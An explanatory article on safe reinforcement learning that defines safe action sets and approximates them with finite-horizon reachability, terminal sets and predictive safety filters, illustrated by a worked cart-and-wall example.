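# Safe action sets in reinforcement learning and how to approximate them with finite-horizon reachability

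## Why is obeying the limits now not enough to stay safe later?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a controller (also called an agent) improves through trial and error. It acts on a system, such as a robot or a chemical plant, observes the result and any penalty, and adjusts its behaviour. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the system must respect, often during learning as well as after it. One way to enforce them is to work out a safe action set for each situation and let the controller choose only from that set, which contains the actions after which it can still respect every limit forever. Computing these sets exactly is too hard for most systems, so engineers approximate them by tracing all the states the system could reach over a limited number of steps.

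### Basic concepts

The state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position and velocity. The action a is whatever the controller sets, such as a force or a valve opening. Control engineers usually call it the "input". At each time step, the controller takes an action a in state s and the system moves to a next state s+, which may depend partly on chance. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, the system is a Markov process.

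A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, a = π(s), while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. Each step incurs a stage cost L(s, a), and the aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected total,

J(π) = E[ L(s0, a0) + γ L(s1, a1) + γ² L(s2, a2) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

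The learner does not know the probabilities, only the transitions it has seen, so it has to try another action to find out whether that action would have had a lower cost. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, explain this for policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a policy in small steps to lower the cost. Such a method needs to know how the expected cost changes when the action moves slightly away from π(s). It cannot learn this from data that contain only π(s), so the learner must apply actions that differ from its policy. This is called exploration, and in practice it usually means adding random noise to the action, which can be risky on a real machine.

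Model predictive control (MPC) is a method from control engineering that uses a model of the system. At each step, the controller optimises a plan over a finite horizon, applies its first action, measures the new state and plans again. In robust MPC, the plan must respect the limits for every disturbance in some bounded set, not just for the future that the model predicts.

A constraint function h(s, a) expresses the limits. It is at most zero exactly when state s and action a are acceptable now. The limits can apply to the state alone (staying off the wall), the action alone (the motor's maximum force), or both together.

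### A cart and a wall

Consider a cart on a track with a wall at position 10. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and in each step

p+ = p + v

v+ = v + a + w.

The controller chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1. The disturbance w, a gust or a slope in the track, lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the controller cannot foresee it. The only constraint is that p must be at most 10, so h = p − 10. An action changes the next velocity, but it affects the position only one step after that, because the next position is already fixed at p + v.

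The cart starts at p = 4 with v = 2. The controller accelerates once, with a = +1, and then brakes with full force until the cart stops.

| Step | Action | Worst disturbance (w = +0.2) | No disturbance | Most helpful disturbance (w = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | p = 4, v = 2 | p = 4, v = 2 | p = 4, v = 2 |
| 1 | −1 | p = 6, v = 3.2 | p = 6, v = 3 | p = 6, v = 2.8 |
| 2 | −1 | p = 9.2, v = 2.4 | p = 9, v = 2 | p = 8.8, v = 1.6 |
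| 3 | | p = 11.6 | p = 11 | p = 10.4 |

With the worst disturbance, the cart's positions are 6, 9.2 and 11.6. The acceleration broke no limit when the controller applied it, and the cart was still within the limit two steps later, but after that acceleration no braking could prevent the crash. The cart also crashes with no disturbance (6, 9, 11), and even when every disturbance pushes it away from the wall. Without disturbance, the position two steps after any state is p + 2v + a, so full braking from p = 6 and v = 3 gives 6 + 6 − 1 = 11. If the controller had braked at the start, the cart would have stopped at 7, or at most 7.6 with the worst disturbance.

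Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) draw the distinction that the cart illustrates in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. The system is safe at time k if h is at most zero at that time, and the controller can also guarantee safety at all later times if it takes its action at time k from the safe action set S(s). They describe S by a separate set of inequalities, which typically differ from h. They must differ for the cart, because h depends only on the position, while any description of the safe actions must also involve the velocity. In the starting state, h allows a = +1 but S excludes it.

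In viability theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure for all time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the kernel to explain why a controller that only stays out of the failure states at each step may reach a state where it can no longer avoid them. In the toy spaceship example from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), states 1, 2 and 3 are viable, while state 4 is not yet a failure but leads unavoidably to one. The same is true of the cart at p = 6 with v = 3.

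Papers use the term "safe state" differently, which causes confusion. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls every state that has not yet failed "safe", and notes that some of these states inevitably lead to failure. It is clearer to reserve "safe state" for a state in which at least one safe action remains. By that definition, the cart stops being safe at step 1, two steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

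### What penalties can and cannot do

The obvious remedy within reinforcement learning is to penalize violations. *FAITH* (2026) describes penalty methods as replacing the reward r with r − β[h(s)]₊, where β is a positive number and [h]₊ equals h when h is positive and zero otherwise. For the cart in the worst case, this penalty is zero at positions 4, 6 and 9.2, and it first appears at 11.6. Reinforcement learning methods can trace a late penalty back to an early action, but they need crashes to learn from. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes most existing approaches for penalizing the policy only after a violation and not encouraging it beforehand to keep its distance from the limits.

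Even if crashes during training do not matter because training takes place in a simulator, the finished policy may still accept some risk of crashing. Suppose an action improves the objective by 1 but leads to a crash with probability ε, and a crash carries a penalty of 1,000. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth taking under the penalised objective whenever ε is below one in a thousand. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to one in a million. If random disturbances allow arbitrarily small crash probabilities, no finite penalty rules out every such action, so a larger penalty makes violations rarer but not impossible.

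A second approach limits the expected sum of violations instead of penalising them. The learner minimises its cost subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d, where c measures how badly a step violates the constraints and d is the budget. This is usually called a constrained Markov decision process. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept the formulation for things like battery use or wear, where an occasional excess does little harm, but object to it where any violation is a catastrophe. Researchers commonly set the budget at 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks, but it is hard to say what an acceptable budget of collisions with people would be.

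Many algorithms for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier, effectively a penalty weight that the algorithm tunes as it learns. According to Wagner and colleagues, small weights tend to give unsafe policies, large weights tend to give policies too cautious to do the task, and the results depend heavily on the tuning. They replace the budget with the requirement that the probability of ever violating the constraint be zero. That is the right target for catastrophic failures. But their convergence proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm on finite problems, and they assume that violations during training happen where they do no harm.

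There is a good argument for the common practice of penalising failure. Massiani and colleagues proved that for deterministic systems, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, and any larger penalty also works. Roughly, this is because an unsafe choice in such a system is certain to lead to failure and rewards are bounded, so a large enough penalty outweighs anything the choice could earn. They also point to a benchmark in which plain penalties did better than algorithms designed for constraints.

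The theorem applies to the optimal controller, though, not to a learner that is still training. Massiani and colleagues leave approximation errors aside, and they warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. A designer usually can't compute how large the penalty must be, either. Randomness in the policy weakens the guarantee further. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies learners that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random, a common way to encourage exploration. For these learners, a large penalty secures only approximate safety. In its overview of methods, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

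A hard restriction to the actions in S(s) prevents the learner in state s from trading safety for performance, no matter how much an unsafe action would improve its objective or how little it has learned so far. The restriction also has to cover exploration, as Gros and Zanon stress, so the learner can no longer add noise freely. If the set is correct, this protects the system from the first trial onwards. One way to impose the restriction is a predictive safety filter, which checks a proposed action by planning a way back to safety.

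Enforcing a hard constraint requires a model and a bound on its errors before learning begins, and an overly large bound rules out harmless actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power grid. It finds soft constraints adequate in simulation, for preferences, and for violations the system can recover from, such as going slightly too fast. It advises using both, with penalties during training and a hard filter on the actions the machine executes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that some safety requirements cannot sensibly be expressed as a smooth numerical penalty, which is another reason not to rely on penalties alone.

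### Where the idea came from

Control theorists worked on this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) considered systems whose disturbances are known only to lie in bounded sets. They asked when a controller can keep the state inside a "target tube", a sequence of permitted regions, one for each time step, even under the worst possible disturbances. To get a guarantee, they modeled the disturbances as the choices of an opponent trying to force the state out of the tube.

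Their solution works backwards from the last region. First shrink that region to the points that stay inside it whatever disturbance comes on top. Then find all the states from which some action leads into the shrunken region, keep those that also lie in the region permitted at that earlier time, and repeat. For the cart, two rounds of this leave the states with

p ≤ 10, p + v ≤ 10 and p + 2v ≤ 10.8.

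After the acceleration and the worst disturbance, the cart is at p = 6 with v = 3.2. It passes the first two tests but fails the third, because 6 + 6.4 = 12.4. Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that the controller can keep a trajectory that starts inside the computed sets within the tube against every disturbance, but that disturbances can force a violation from any state outside those sets, whatever the controller does.

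Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem to an unlimited future. The usual approach in optimal control penalises deviations from a reference point, which keeps the state near that point only indirectly. Bertsekas instead required the state to stay in a region, which amounts to a cost of zero while every constraint holds and of infinity once any constraint fails. He conceded that this requirement does not distinguish small deviations from large ones. Its advantage is that the solution is a collection of control laws, from which the designer can pick the one that behaves best in other respects. This matters a great deal for learning because a learning algorithm can make that choice.

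Bertsekas (2015) writes in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* that the target tube problem was first formulated in his doctoral research at MIT, although the 1971 paper credits others with earlier work on parts of it. The same sets later became part of MPC. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) notes that MPC researchers use the term "robust controllable set" for the set of states from which a controller can keep the system in the tube.

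Researchers then brought the idea into reinforcement learning through robust MPC, between about 2018 and 2020. Gros and Zanon used a robust MPC scheme as the policy, with hard constraints for safety and parameters that the learning adjusts. Gros and colleagues studied a looser coupling, in which the learner proposes an action and the controller applies the nearest safe one. They credit Wabersich and co-workers, among others, with proposing it in 2019. Both papers assume that a safe action set exists. Gros and Zanon also briefly sketch how to build one by following every state that the process could reach after a given action.

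## How is the set of safe actions defined?

Gros and Zanon sketch a short but complete definition of the set of safe actions. An action is safe if every state that could come after it satisfies the constraints.

### Following every possible state

The constraint function h(s, a) usually has several components, one for each limit. If the motor's limits are included, the cart has

h(s, a) = (p − 10, a − 1, −a − 1).

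The first component is a pure state constraint and the other two are pure input constraints. A rule that v + a must stay below 3 would be a mixed constraint, because the acceptable accelerations would depend on the current velocity. Gros and Zanon assume for simplicity that h is convex, so if two state-action pairs are acceptable, every pair on the straight line between them is too.

The next ingredient is the one-step support, the set of states that can occur one step after action a in state s:

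X+(s, a) = { s+ : P[s+ | s, a] > 0 },

where P[s+ | s, a] is the probability density of the next state. For the cart at p = 4 and v = 2, the action a = +1 leads to position 6 and any velocity from 2.8 to 3.2. Only the range matters here. A gust that blows once in a million steps counts as much as one that blows every minute.

To look further ahead, one has to assume something about the later actions. The backup policy π^s is the rule that supplies them. The reachable set X_k contains the states that can occur k steps ahead, and Gros and Zanon compute it one step at a time, starting from X_1 = X+(s, a):

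X_k = X+(X_{k−1}, π^s(X_{k−1})).

This formula needs careful reading. Taken literally, it combines every state in X_{k−1} with every action that the backup policy might take anywhere in X_{k−1}. In reality the policy observes the state and responds to that state, so the correct set is

X_k = the union of X+(s', π^s(s')) over all states s' in X_{k−1}.

The difference can be large. Suppose we ignore the wall, the cart's velocity is between −0.2 and 0.2, and the backup policy is a = −v, which cancels the velocity. Only the disturbance remains after each step, so the velocity stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The literal reading also pairs a velocity of 0.2 with the action +0.2, which the policy would take only at a velocity of −0.2. It gives velocities up to 0.6 after one step and up to 1.4 after two, so a policy that keeps the velocity in range appears to lose control of the cart.

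The action a belongs to the safe action set S(s) if two conditions hold:

- h(s, a) ≤ 0, so the action is acceptable now.
- There is a backup policy π^s such that h(s', π^s(s')) ≤ 0 for every state s' in X_k and every k ≥ 1.

The second condition requires a single policy that works for all possible futures. The policy can react to a gust once the gust has changed the state, but it can't know in advance which gusts will come. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) also counts an action as safe if some policy, applied from the next step onwards, satisfies the constraints at all times.

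### A test that looks one step ahead

The definition refers to an infinite future, but an equivalent form refers only to the next step. Write X_safe for the set of safe states, those with at least one safe action. Then a belongs to S(s) exactly when

h(s, a) ≤ 0 and X+(s, a) lies wholly within X_safe.

To see why, suppose first that a is in S(s), and let π^s be a backup policy that keeps the system within the constraints after a is applied. If the controller follows π^s from any possible next state s', it can reach only states already in X_2, X_3 and so on. The constraints hold on all of these, so π^s(s') is a safe action in s', and s' is a safe state.

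Now suppose that a is acceptable and that every possible next state is safe. Let μ be a policy that chooses a safe action in each safe state. By the argument just given, μ leads from safe states only to safe states. With μ as the backup policy, every X_k therefore lies within X_safe and the constraints hold at every step, so a is in S(s).

The set is useful for learning because the constraints hold whichever safe action μ picks in each state. Each safe action leads to a state where another safe action exists, so the controller never reaches a state with no safe action. This is true even though a different backup policy may have certified each action and the controller may abandon each of these policies after a single step. The controller can therefore follow a half-trained policy, explore at random within S(s), or act differently each time it visits the same state.

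Considering only backup policies that depend solely on the current state also doesn't exclude any safe actions. In *Infinite Time Reachability*, Bertsekas showed that if a control law that changes over time can keep the state in a region forever, a fixed one can too.

### The largest invariant set

Control theorists call a set of states robust control invariant if every state in it has an acceptable action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) proves that a set has this one-step property if and only if some controller keeps the state in the set forever. The set of safe states has this property because a safe action leads only to safe states.

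X_safe is also the largest robust control invariant set. If K is any robust control invariant set, each state in K has an acceptable action that keeps the system in K. A policy that always chooses such an action satisfies the constraints forever from any starting state in K, so every state in K is safe and K lies within X_safe.

Bertsekas proved the corresponding result in 1972 in different terms. He called a region "infinitely reachable" if a controller can keep the state in it forever from at least one starting point, and "strongly reachable" if this is possible from every starting point. The cart's permitted region, p ≤ 10, is infinitely reachable but not strongly reachable, because from p = 9 and v = 3 the next position is 12 whatever the controller does. An infinitely reachable region always contains a largest strongly reachable one, which is the set of safe states. Blanchini (1999)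 surveyed the literature on invariant sets in *Set invariance in control*. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a research overview, states that a controller can guarantee the constraints at all times if and only if the state lies in a robust control invariant set.

The one-step form of S(s) contains the actions whose possible next states all lie in the largest invariant set. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) note in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that any policy that enforces the constraints from every state where this is possible must choose from these actions. Restricting a learner to the exact S(s) therefore rules out no safe policy, and performance suffers only if the better policy was unsafe.

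Rungger and Tabuada call computing X_safe an open problem for most types of constraint, including those made up of several polytopes (shapes with flat sides). *Controlled invariant sets* (2021) notes that the standard method, which shrinks the permitted region step by step as Bertsekas did, scales poorly with the number of state variables and may never terminate. Gros and Zanon's approach is appealing because it tests one action by following its consequences forward, which avoids computing the whole set.

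### The exact answer for the cart

The cart is simple enough for an exact calculation, which needs to consider only one backup policy and one sequence of gusts instead of all of them. The cart is what Saoud and Arcak call a monotone system, meaning that raising the position, velocity, action or disturbance never lowers the next position or velocity. Also, lowering the position or velocity of an acceptable state leaves it acceptable. Saoud and Arcak prove that, under these two conditions, the largest invariant set stays the same if the controller uses only its smallest action and the disturbance takes only its largest value. For the cart, these are a = −1 and w = +0.2.

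Full braking is therefore the best backup policy. Once the cart has stopped, the same action makes it reverse, which breaks no limit because there is no wall behind it. The worst case when the cart starts at p = 4 and v = 2 and first takes action a is as follows.

| Steps ahead | Worst velocity | Worst position | Requirement for p ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 + a | 6 | none |
| 2 | 1.4 + a | 8.2 + a | a ≤ 1.8 |
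| 3 | 0.6 + a | 9.6 + 2a | a ≤ 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 + a | 10.2 + 3a | a ≤ −1/15 |
| 5 | −1 + a | 10 + 4a | a ≤ 0 |

From step 5 onwards the velocity is at most zero for any permitted a, so the cart comes no closer to the wall. The strictest requirement comes from step 4, and the safe action set is

S(4, 2) = [−1, −1/15].

Even coasting is unsafe, because with a = 0 the cart can reach position 10.2 four steps later despite full braking from the next step on. Without the disturbance (w = 0), the same calculation gives [−1, 1/3], which would allow coasting and some acceleration.

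The one-step form gives the same answer. Against the worst disturbance, full braking reduces the velocity by 0.8 per step, so a state is safe if

p + kv ≤ 10 + 0.4k(k − 1) for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The backward method of Bertsekas and Rhodes produced the first three of these inequalities for the cart. After the action a, the worst next state is p = 6 and v = 2.2 + a. The test for k = 3 then requires 12.6 + 3a ≤ 12.4, which again gives a ≤ −1/15.

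The set shrinks quickly as speed increases. When the cart is at p = 4, six units from the wall, every action from −1 to 1 is safe at v = 1, only full braking is safe at v = 2.7, and no action is safe at any higher speed.

### What counts as a possible state

Gros and Zanon define the one-step support as the set of points where a density is positive. This is slightly ambiguous, because changing a density at a single point can change where it is positive without changing any probability. The cart's next position is certain, so its possible next states form a line segment with no area, and they have no density over positions and velocities.

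Probability theorists avoid both problems by defining the support as the smallest closed set that has probability one. A state belongs to this set if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If the probability density of the gust w falls to zero at −0.2 and 0.2, the closed support still includes these two endpoints, but the set of points with positive density does not.

The endpoints rarely matter, because if h is continuous and at most zero for all gusts below 0.2, it is also at most zero at 0.2. They can matter if the constraint is a strict inequality, as in Gros and Zanon's companion paper on stochastic policies, which requires h < 0 instead of h ≤ 0 at later states. For the cart, the action −1/15 brings the worst position to exactly 10, so the strict inequality excludes only that action if the support includes the endpoints.

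The definition of S(s) in terms of every state in the support also has to agree with the informal description of safety "with probability one". The two agree if h(s', π^s(s')) is continuous in s'. A violation at one state in the support then implies violations throughout a small neighbourhood of that state, which has positive probability. Conversely, if no state in the support violates the constraints, a violation at step k has probability zero. There are countably many steps, so the probability of ever violating the constraints is also zero.

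Without continuity, the two can differ. For example, a backup policy might brake the cart at every velocity except exactly 3, where it accelerates. If gusts vary continuously, the cart has zero probability of moving at exactly 3, but the recursion still accounts for what would happen at that velocity. The test may therefore err on the side of caution by rejecting actions that are safe with probability one.

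Bertsekas worked with sets of disturbances, but noted that when disturbances have probabilities, the policy must also be measurable, meaning regular enough for the probabilities to be well defined. He showed that if some policy keeps the state in the region, a measurable one does too, provided the dynamics are continuous with an added disturbance and the sets are compact (closed and bounded).

The support also has to be bounded, at least for a system like the cart. A Gaussian gust can be arbitrarily large, so no state of the cart would be safe with probability one.

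### Why safe actions can lie on two sides of an unsafe one

The cart's safe action set is a single interval, but Gros and colleagues point out that S(s) can be complex and non-convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Obstacles can make the safe set non-convex. Suppose a vehicle is one step away from a post that blocks sideways positions between −0.5 and 0.5, and its next sideways position is y + a, with a between −1 and 1. From y = 0 it can pass on the left or on the right, so the safe actions are [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. This set is not convex, because −1 and 1 are both safe but their average, 0, takes the vehicle straight into the post.

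Here the constraint itself is non-convex, but nonlinear dynamics can have the same effect even if the constraint is convex. Take a machine whose temperature z must not exceed 10, with a fan that cools it equally well in either direction of rotation:

z+ = z + 1 − 4a², with a between −1 and 1.

At z = 10, the fan has to run at half speed or more in either direction, so the safe actions are again [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], even though the limit on z is convex.

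Neither problem arises for a linear system with an added disturbance and a convex h. Given two safe actions, each with its own backup policy, the controller can apply the average of the actions, then at each later step the average of the actions the two policies would take against the same gusts. Because the system is linear, each resulting state is the average of the corresponding states in the two plans, and it satisfies the constraints because h is convex. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) includes the matching result for states: if the permitted region is convex, so is the set of states from which a controller can stay in it for any given number of steps.

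If the safe action set is not convex, a controller that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one may find several equally near. For the vehicle facing the post, −0.5 and 0.5 are equally close to the proposed action 0. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the safe action set is convex. They consider the assumption mild because engineers usually work with convex inner approximations. For the vehicle, however, a convex inner approximation has to exclude all the safe actions on one side of the post.

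### Choosing the backup policy in advance

The definition requires only that some backup policy exist, but searching all possible policies is infeasible for most systems. According to Gros and Zanon, the backup policy should ideally be the learned policy itself, but for computational reasons designers typically choose one in advance that stabilises the system.

The advantage of using the learned policy is that the reachable sets would describe what the system will actually do. But the policy changes with every learning update, so the designer would have to recompute the sets each time, and following a set of states through a large neural network takes a lot of computation. The definition would also be circular, because the learned policy is allowed to choose only actions in S(s), and S(s) would depend on how that policy behaves. And a policy that performs well is not necessarily useful for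 proving that actions are safe. The best backup policy for the cart simply brakes, whereas a learned policy would probably drive it somewhere quickly.

Fixing the backup policy can only shrink the set of certified actions. An action that passes the test with one particular policy is in S(s), because S(s) only requires that some suitable policy exists, but an action that fails might still pass with another policy. The certified set is therefore an inner approximation of S(s), and the full S(s) is the union of the certified sets over all backup policies.

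A poor choice of backup policy can exclude most of the safe actions. With full braking as the backup, the cart at p = 4 and v = 2 can use any action in [−1, −1/15]. If the backup brakes at only half force, with a = −0.5, the strictest requirement comes six steps ahead, where the worst-case position is 14 + 5a, and the certified set shrinks to [−1, −0.8], about a fifth of the safe interval. With coasting as the backup, no action is certified, because the gusts can keep the cart moving towards the wall forever. Full braking can still keep the cart safe from the same state, so an empty certified set doesn't prove that a state is unsafe.

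A fixed backup policy does preserve the guarantee that the controller always has a certified action. If an action passes the test, the backup action will also pass in whatever state comes next, because the test already covered everything that can follow. The controller can therefore use the backup policy whenever it finds no other certified action.

According to Gros and Zanon, the designer may also optimise the backup policy to keep the reachable sets small. Full braking does not adjust for gusts, so the range of possible velocities widens by 0.4 with every step. A better backup policy brakes at 0.8 by default and reserves the remaining 0.2 to cancel the latest gust, which keeps the range at 0.4. Its worst-case positions are the same as under full braking, so it certifies the same set, [−1, −1/15]. The smaller reachable sets therefore add no safe actions for the cart, but they would help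 if there were a second wall behind it.

Gros and Zanon use this kind of backup policy in their robust linear MPC scheme. It combines a planned sequence of actions with a correction proportional to the deviation from the planned states. The optimiser computes a new plan at every step, so only the correction rule stays fixed. An action counts as safe if at least one plan keeps the system within its constraints after that action.

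## What does a check over a finite horizon prove?

The cart calculation could stop after five steps because the cart was no longer moving towards the wall by then. Most systems have no such obvious stopping point. The definition of S(s) covers all future times, but a computer can calculate the reachable sets only up to some horizon N. The designer therefore has to decide what to require of the states in X_N.

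### Two ways to stop

The simplest test requires only that the constraints hold up to step N. Every safe action passes, because a backup policy that satisfies the constraints forever also satisfies them for N steps. Unsafe actions can also pass if the violation comes after step N. The accepted actions therefore form an outer approximation of S(s), meaning a set that contains S(s).

A stricter test also requires X_N to lie within a terminal set, a set of acceptable states from which a known policy respects the constraints forever. Every action that passes this test is safe, because the controller can follow the backup policy until step N and the terminal policy from then on. But the test rejects the safe actions after which the system needs more than N steps to reach the terminal set. The accepted actions therefore form an inner approximation, or subset, of the true safe action set.

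For the cart, a suitable terminal set is p ≤ 10 and v ≤ 0, with full braking as the terminal policy. In these states the cart is at rest or moving backward, so its next position is no higher, and its velocity falls by at least 0.8 whatever the gust. The cart therefore never leaves the set, so the set is robust positive invariant. If full braking is also the backup policy, the tests accept the following actions at p = 4 and v = 2.

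| Horizon N | Constraints only | Constraints and terminal set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | none |
| 2 | [−1, 1] | none |
| 3 | [−1, 0.2] | [−1, −0.6] |
| 4 | [−1, −1/15] | [−1, −1/15] |

With N = 2, the constraints-only test accepts full acceleration, although the cart can then hit the wall one step after the horizon. With N = 3, it still accepts a = 0.2, after which the worst gusts take the cart to 10.8 at step 4. The test with the terminal set is too strict. At N = 3, it accepts only actions that bring the cart to rest within three steps, so it rejects all the safe actions between −0.6 and −1/15.

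A longer horizon can only remove actions from the constraints-only column, because it adds requirements. It can only add actions to the terminal-set column, because a system that has reached the terminal set can stay there for another step. The exact set lies between the two. The columns agree at N = 4 because the position limit already requires a ≤ −1/15. This bound makes the worst-case velocity at step 4 negative, so the terminal condition excludes no further actions. When the columns agree, the set is exact for that backup policy, and a longer horizon would not change it.

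The columns do not always converge as N grows. Suppose a backup policy halves the distance to a target at every step, and the terminal set contains only the target itself. Starting anywhere else, the system gets closer to the target but never reaches it, so the second test rejects every action that relies on this policy, however large N is. A terminal set that includes a neighborhood of the target solves the problem.

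Fast systems need long horizons. Full braking against the worst gusts takes v/0.8 steps to stop a cart moving at velocity v, so at v = 20 the second test accepts nothing until N = 25, however far away the wall is. A weak backup policy also requires a longer horizon. If the cart brakes at only half force, the two columns meet at N = 6, and at N = 5 the second test accepts only the action a = −1. Each extra step adds computing time, and if the reachable sets are approximate, their errors may accumulate along the horizon.

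The designer can shorten the horizon by enlarging the terminal set. If the terminal set contains all safe states, N = 1 is enough, and the test becomes the one-step form of S(s). But computing that set was the original problem. In practice the designer chooses how much computation to do in advance, on the terminal set, and how much to leave to the controller at each step.

### Approximating actions and approximating reachable sets

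An inner approximation of the safe actions requires outer approximations of the reachable sets. An action passes the test if every state in X_k is acceptable. If the computed set contains the true X_k plus extra states, the test is harder to pass, but any action that passes is safe. If the computed set omits some reachable states, an unsafe action can pass because the states where it fails were not checked.

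The gusts on the cart reach 0.2. If the designer assumes gusts of up to 0.3, the reachable sets are too large, and the four-step test with the terminal set accepts [−1, −4/15], which excludes some safe actions but admits no unsafe ones. If the designer assumes gusts of at most 0.1, the test accepts [−1, 2/15], which wrongly includes coasting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) likewise requires that, to enforce safety, a learned model's estimate of the one-step support contain every transition that can occur.

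If the designer stops the backward method of Bertsekas and Rhodes after finitely many rounds, the computed set of safe states may also include states from which the controller cannot avoid a violation. For the cart, two rounds give three tests. The state p = 0 and v = 5 passes all three, but the worst gusts carry the cart to p = 12.6 three steps later despite full braking. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) calls such outer sets "not very useful" for designing a controller because they are not robust control invariant.

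Starting from a terminal set and working backwards gives inner approximations instead. One round from the cart's terminal set adds the states with velocities up to 0.8, provided that p + v ≤ 10. The controller can keep the cart in this larger set, and in every set that later rounds produce. For linear systems without disturbances, the method can start from the origin alone. Rungger and Tabuada point out that in this case the designer can stop the computation after any round and still have a usable set and a matching controller.

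### How safety carries over to the next step

A controller that finds a safe action now must also be able to find one at the next step, and it always can if the terminal set is robust positive invariant. Suppose action a passes the N-step test in state s, with backup policy π^s and reachable sets X_1 to X_N.

1. The system moves to some state s_1. This state lies in X_1, because X_1 contains every possible next state.
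2. Let the controller follow π^s from s_1 for the remaining N − 1 steps. The states it can reach lie in the old sets X_2 to X_N. They therefore satisfy the constraints, and the last of them lie in the terminal set.
3. This plan is one step too short for a new N-step test. Append one step of the terminal policy, which keeps the system in the terminal set.
4. The plan now has N steps and meets every condition of the test in s_1, so π^s(s_1) is an acceptable action there.

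The same argument applies at every later step, so if the planning problem has a solution once, it has one at every step afterwards. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

On the cart with N = 4, suppose the controller picks a = −0.1 at p = 4 and v = 2, and the worst gust follows. The cart is now at p = 6 with v = 2.1. The old plan still covers the next three positions, 8.1, 9.4 and 9.9, and the cart is moving backwards when it reaches the last of these. One more step of braking takes it to 9.6, which completes the new four-step plan. The controller does not have to follow this plan and may apply any action that passes the new test. The plan only guarantees that at least one such action exists.

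Without a terminal set, this argument fails at the third step, because a controller can follow the test and still reach a state where no action passes it. Under the constraints-only test with N = 3, the controller may choose a = 0.2. After the worst gust, the cart is at p = 6 with v = 2.4. The same test now rejects every action, because even full braking gives positions 8.4, 10 and 10.8 against further gusts.

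### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this argument into an algorithm that runs alongside any learner. The learner proposes an action a_L. The filter then looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to a_L and ends in a terminal set. If the model is s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), with no disturbance, the filter solves

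minimise ‖a_0 − a_L‖ over a_0, …, a_{N−1}

subject to

s_0 = s,

s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i) and h(s_i, a_i) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, N − 1,

s_N in the terminal set.

The system receives only a_0. If some valid plan begins with the learner's action a_L, the minimum is zero and the filter applies a_L unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest action that begins a valid plan. For the windless cart at p = 4 and v = 2, with N = 4, the filter leaves −0.5 unchanged and changes 0.5 to 1/3.

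The filter searches for a new sequence of actions each time, which lets it accept more actions than a test with one backup policy chosen in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger also confine the plan to combinations of states and actions where the model is accurate enough, so the filter will not rely on a plan that passes through unexplored ones.

A plan that assumes no wind is not enough to keep the real cart safe, since the action 1/3 can lead to position 11.2. The robust version of the filter therefore tightens the constraints along the plan to leave room for model errors. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this version keeps the system safe at a chosen probability level if the filter finds a plan at the start and the model errors are small enough for the chosen tightening.

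Their terminal set is more general than an invariant one. A known controller must keep the system within the constraints forever from any state in the set, but the system may leave the set. For the cart, the states with p ≤ 5 and v between 0 and 0.5 form such a set. Full braking from any of these states keeps the cart safe, although the cart soon rolls backwards and out of the set.

With such a terminal set, step 3 of the proof no longer works, and the filter may fail to find a plan even though it found one at the previous step. The system is still safe because the rest of the last plan remains valid. The filter tries again with a horizon of N − 1, for which the remaining actions of the old plan are a solution. If it keeps failing to find a full-length plan, it shortens the horizon by one at each step. When the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller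 takes over. As soon as the filter finds a full-length plan, it returns to normal operation.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, proved the corresponding result for linear systems with bounded disturbances. The controller stores the last successful plan and, when needed, applies the planned actions plus a correction for the deviation from the planned states. The guarantee covers the terminal set and every state from which the planning problem has a solution. If the terminal set is invariant for the disturbance-free model, the problem stays solvable and the controller doesn't need the stored plan.

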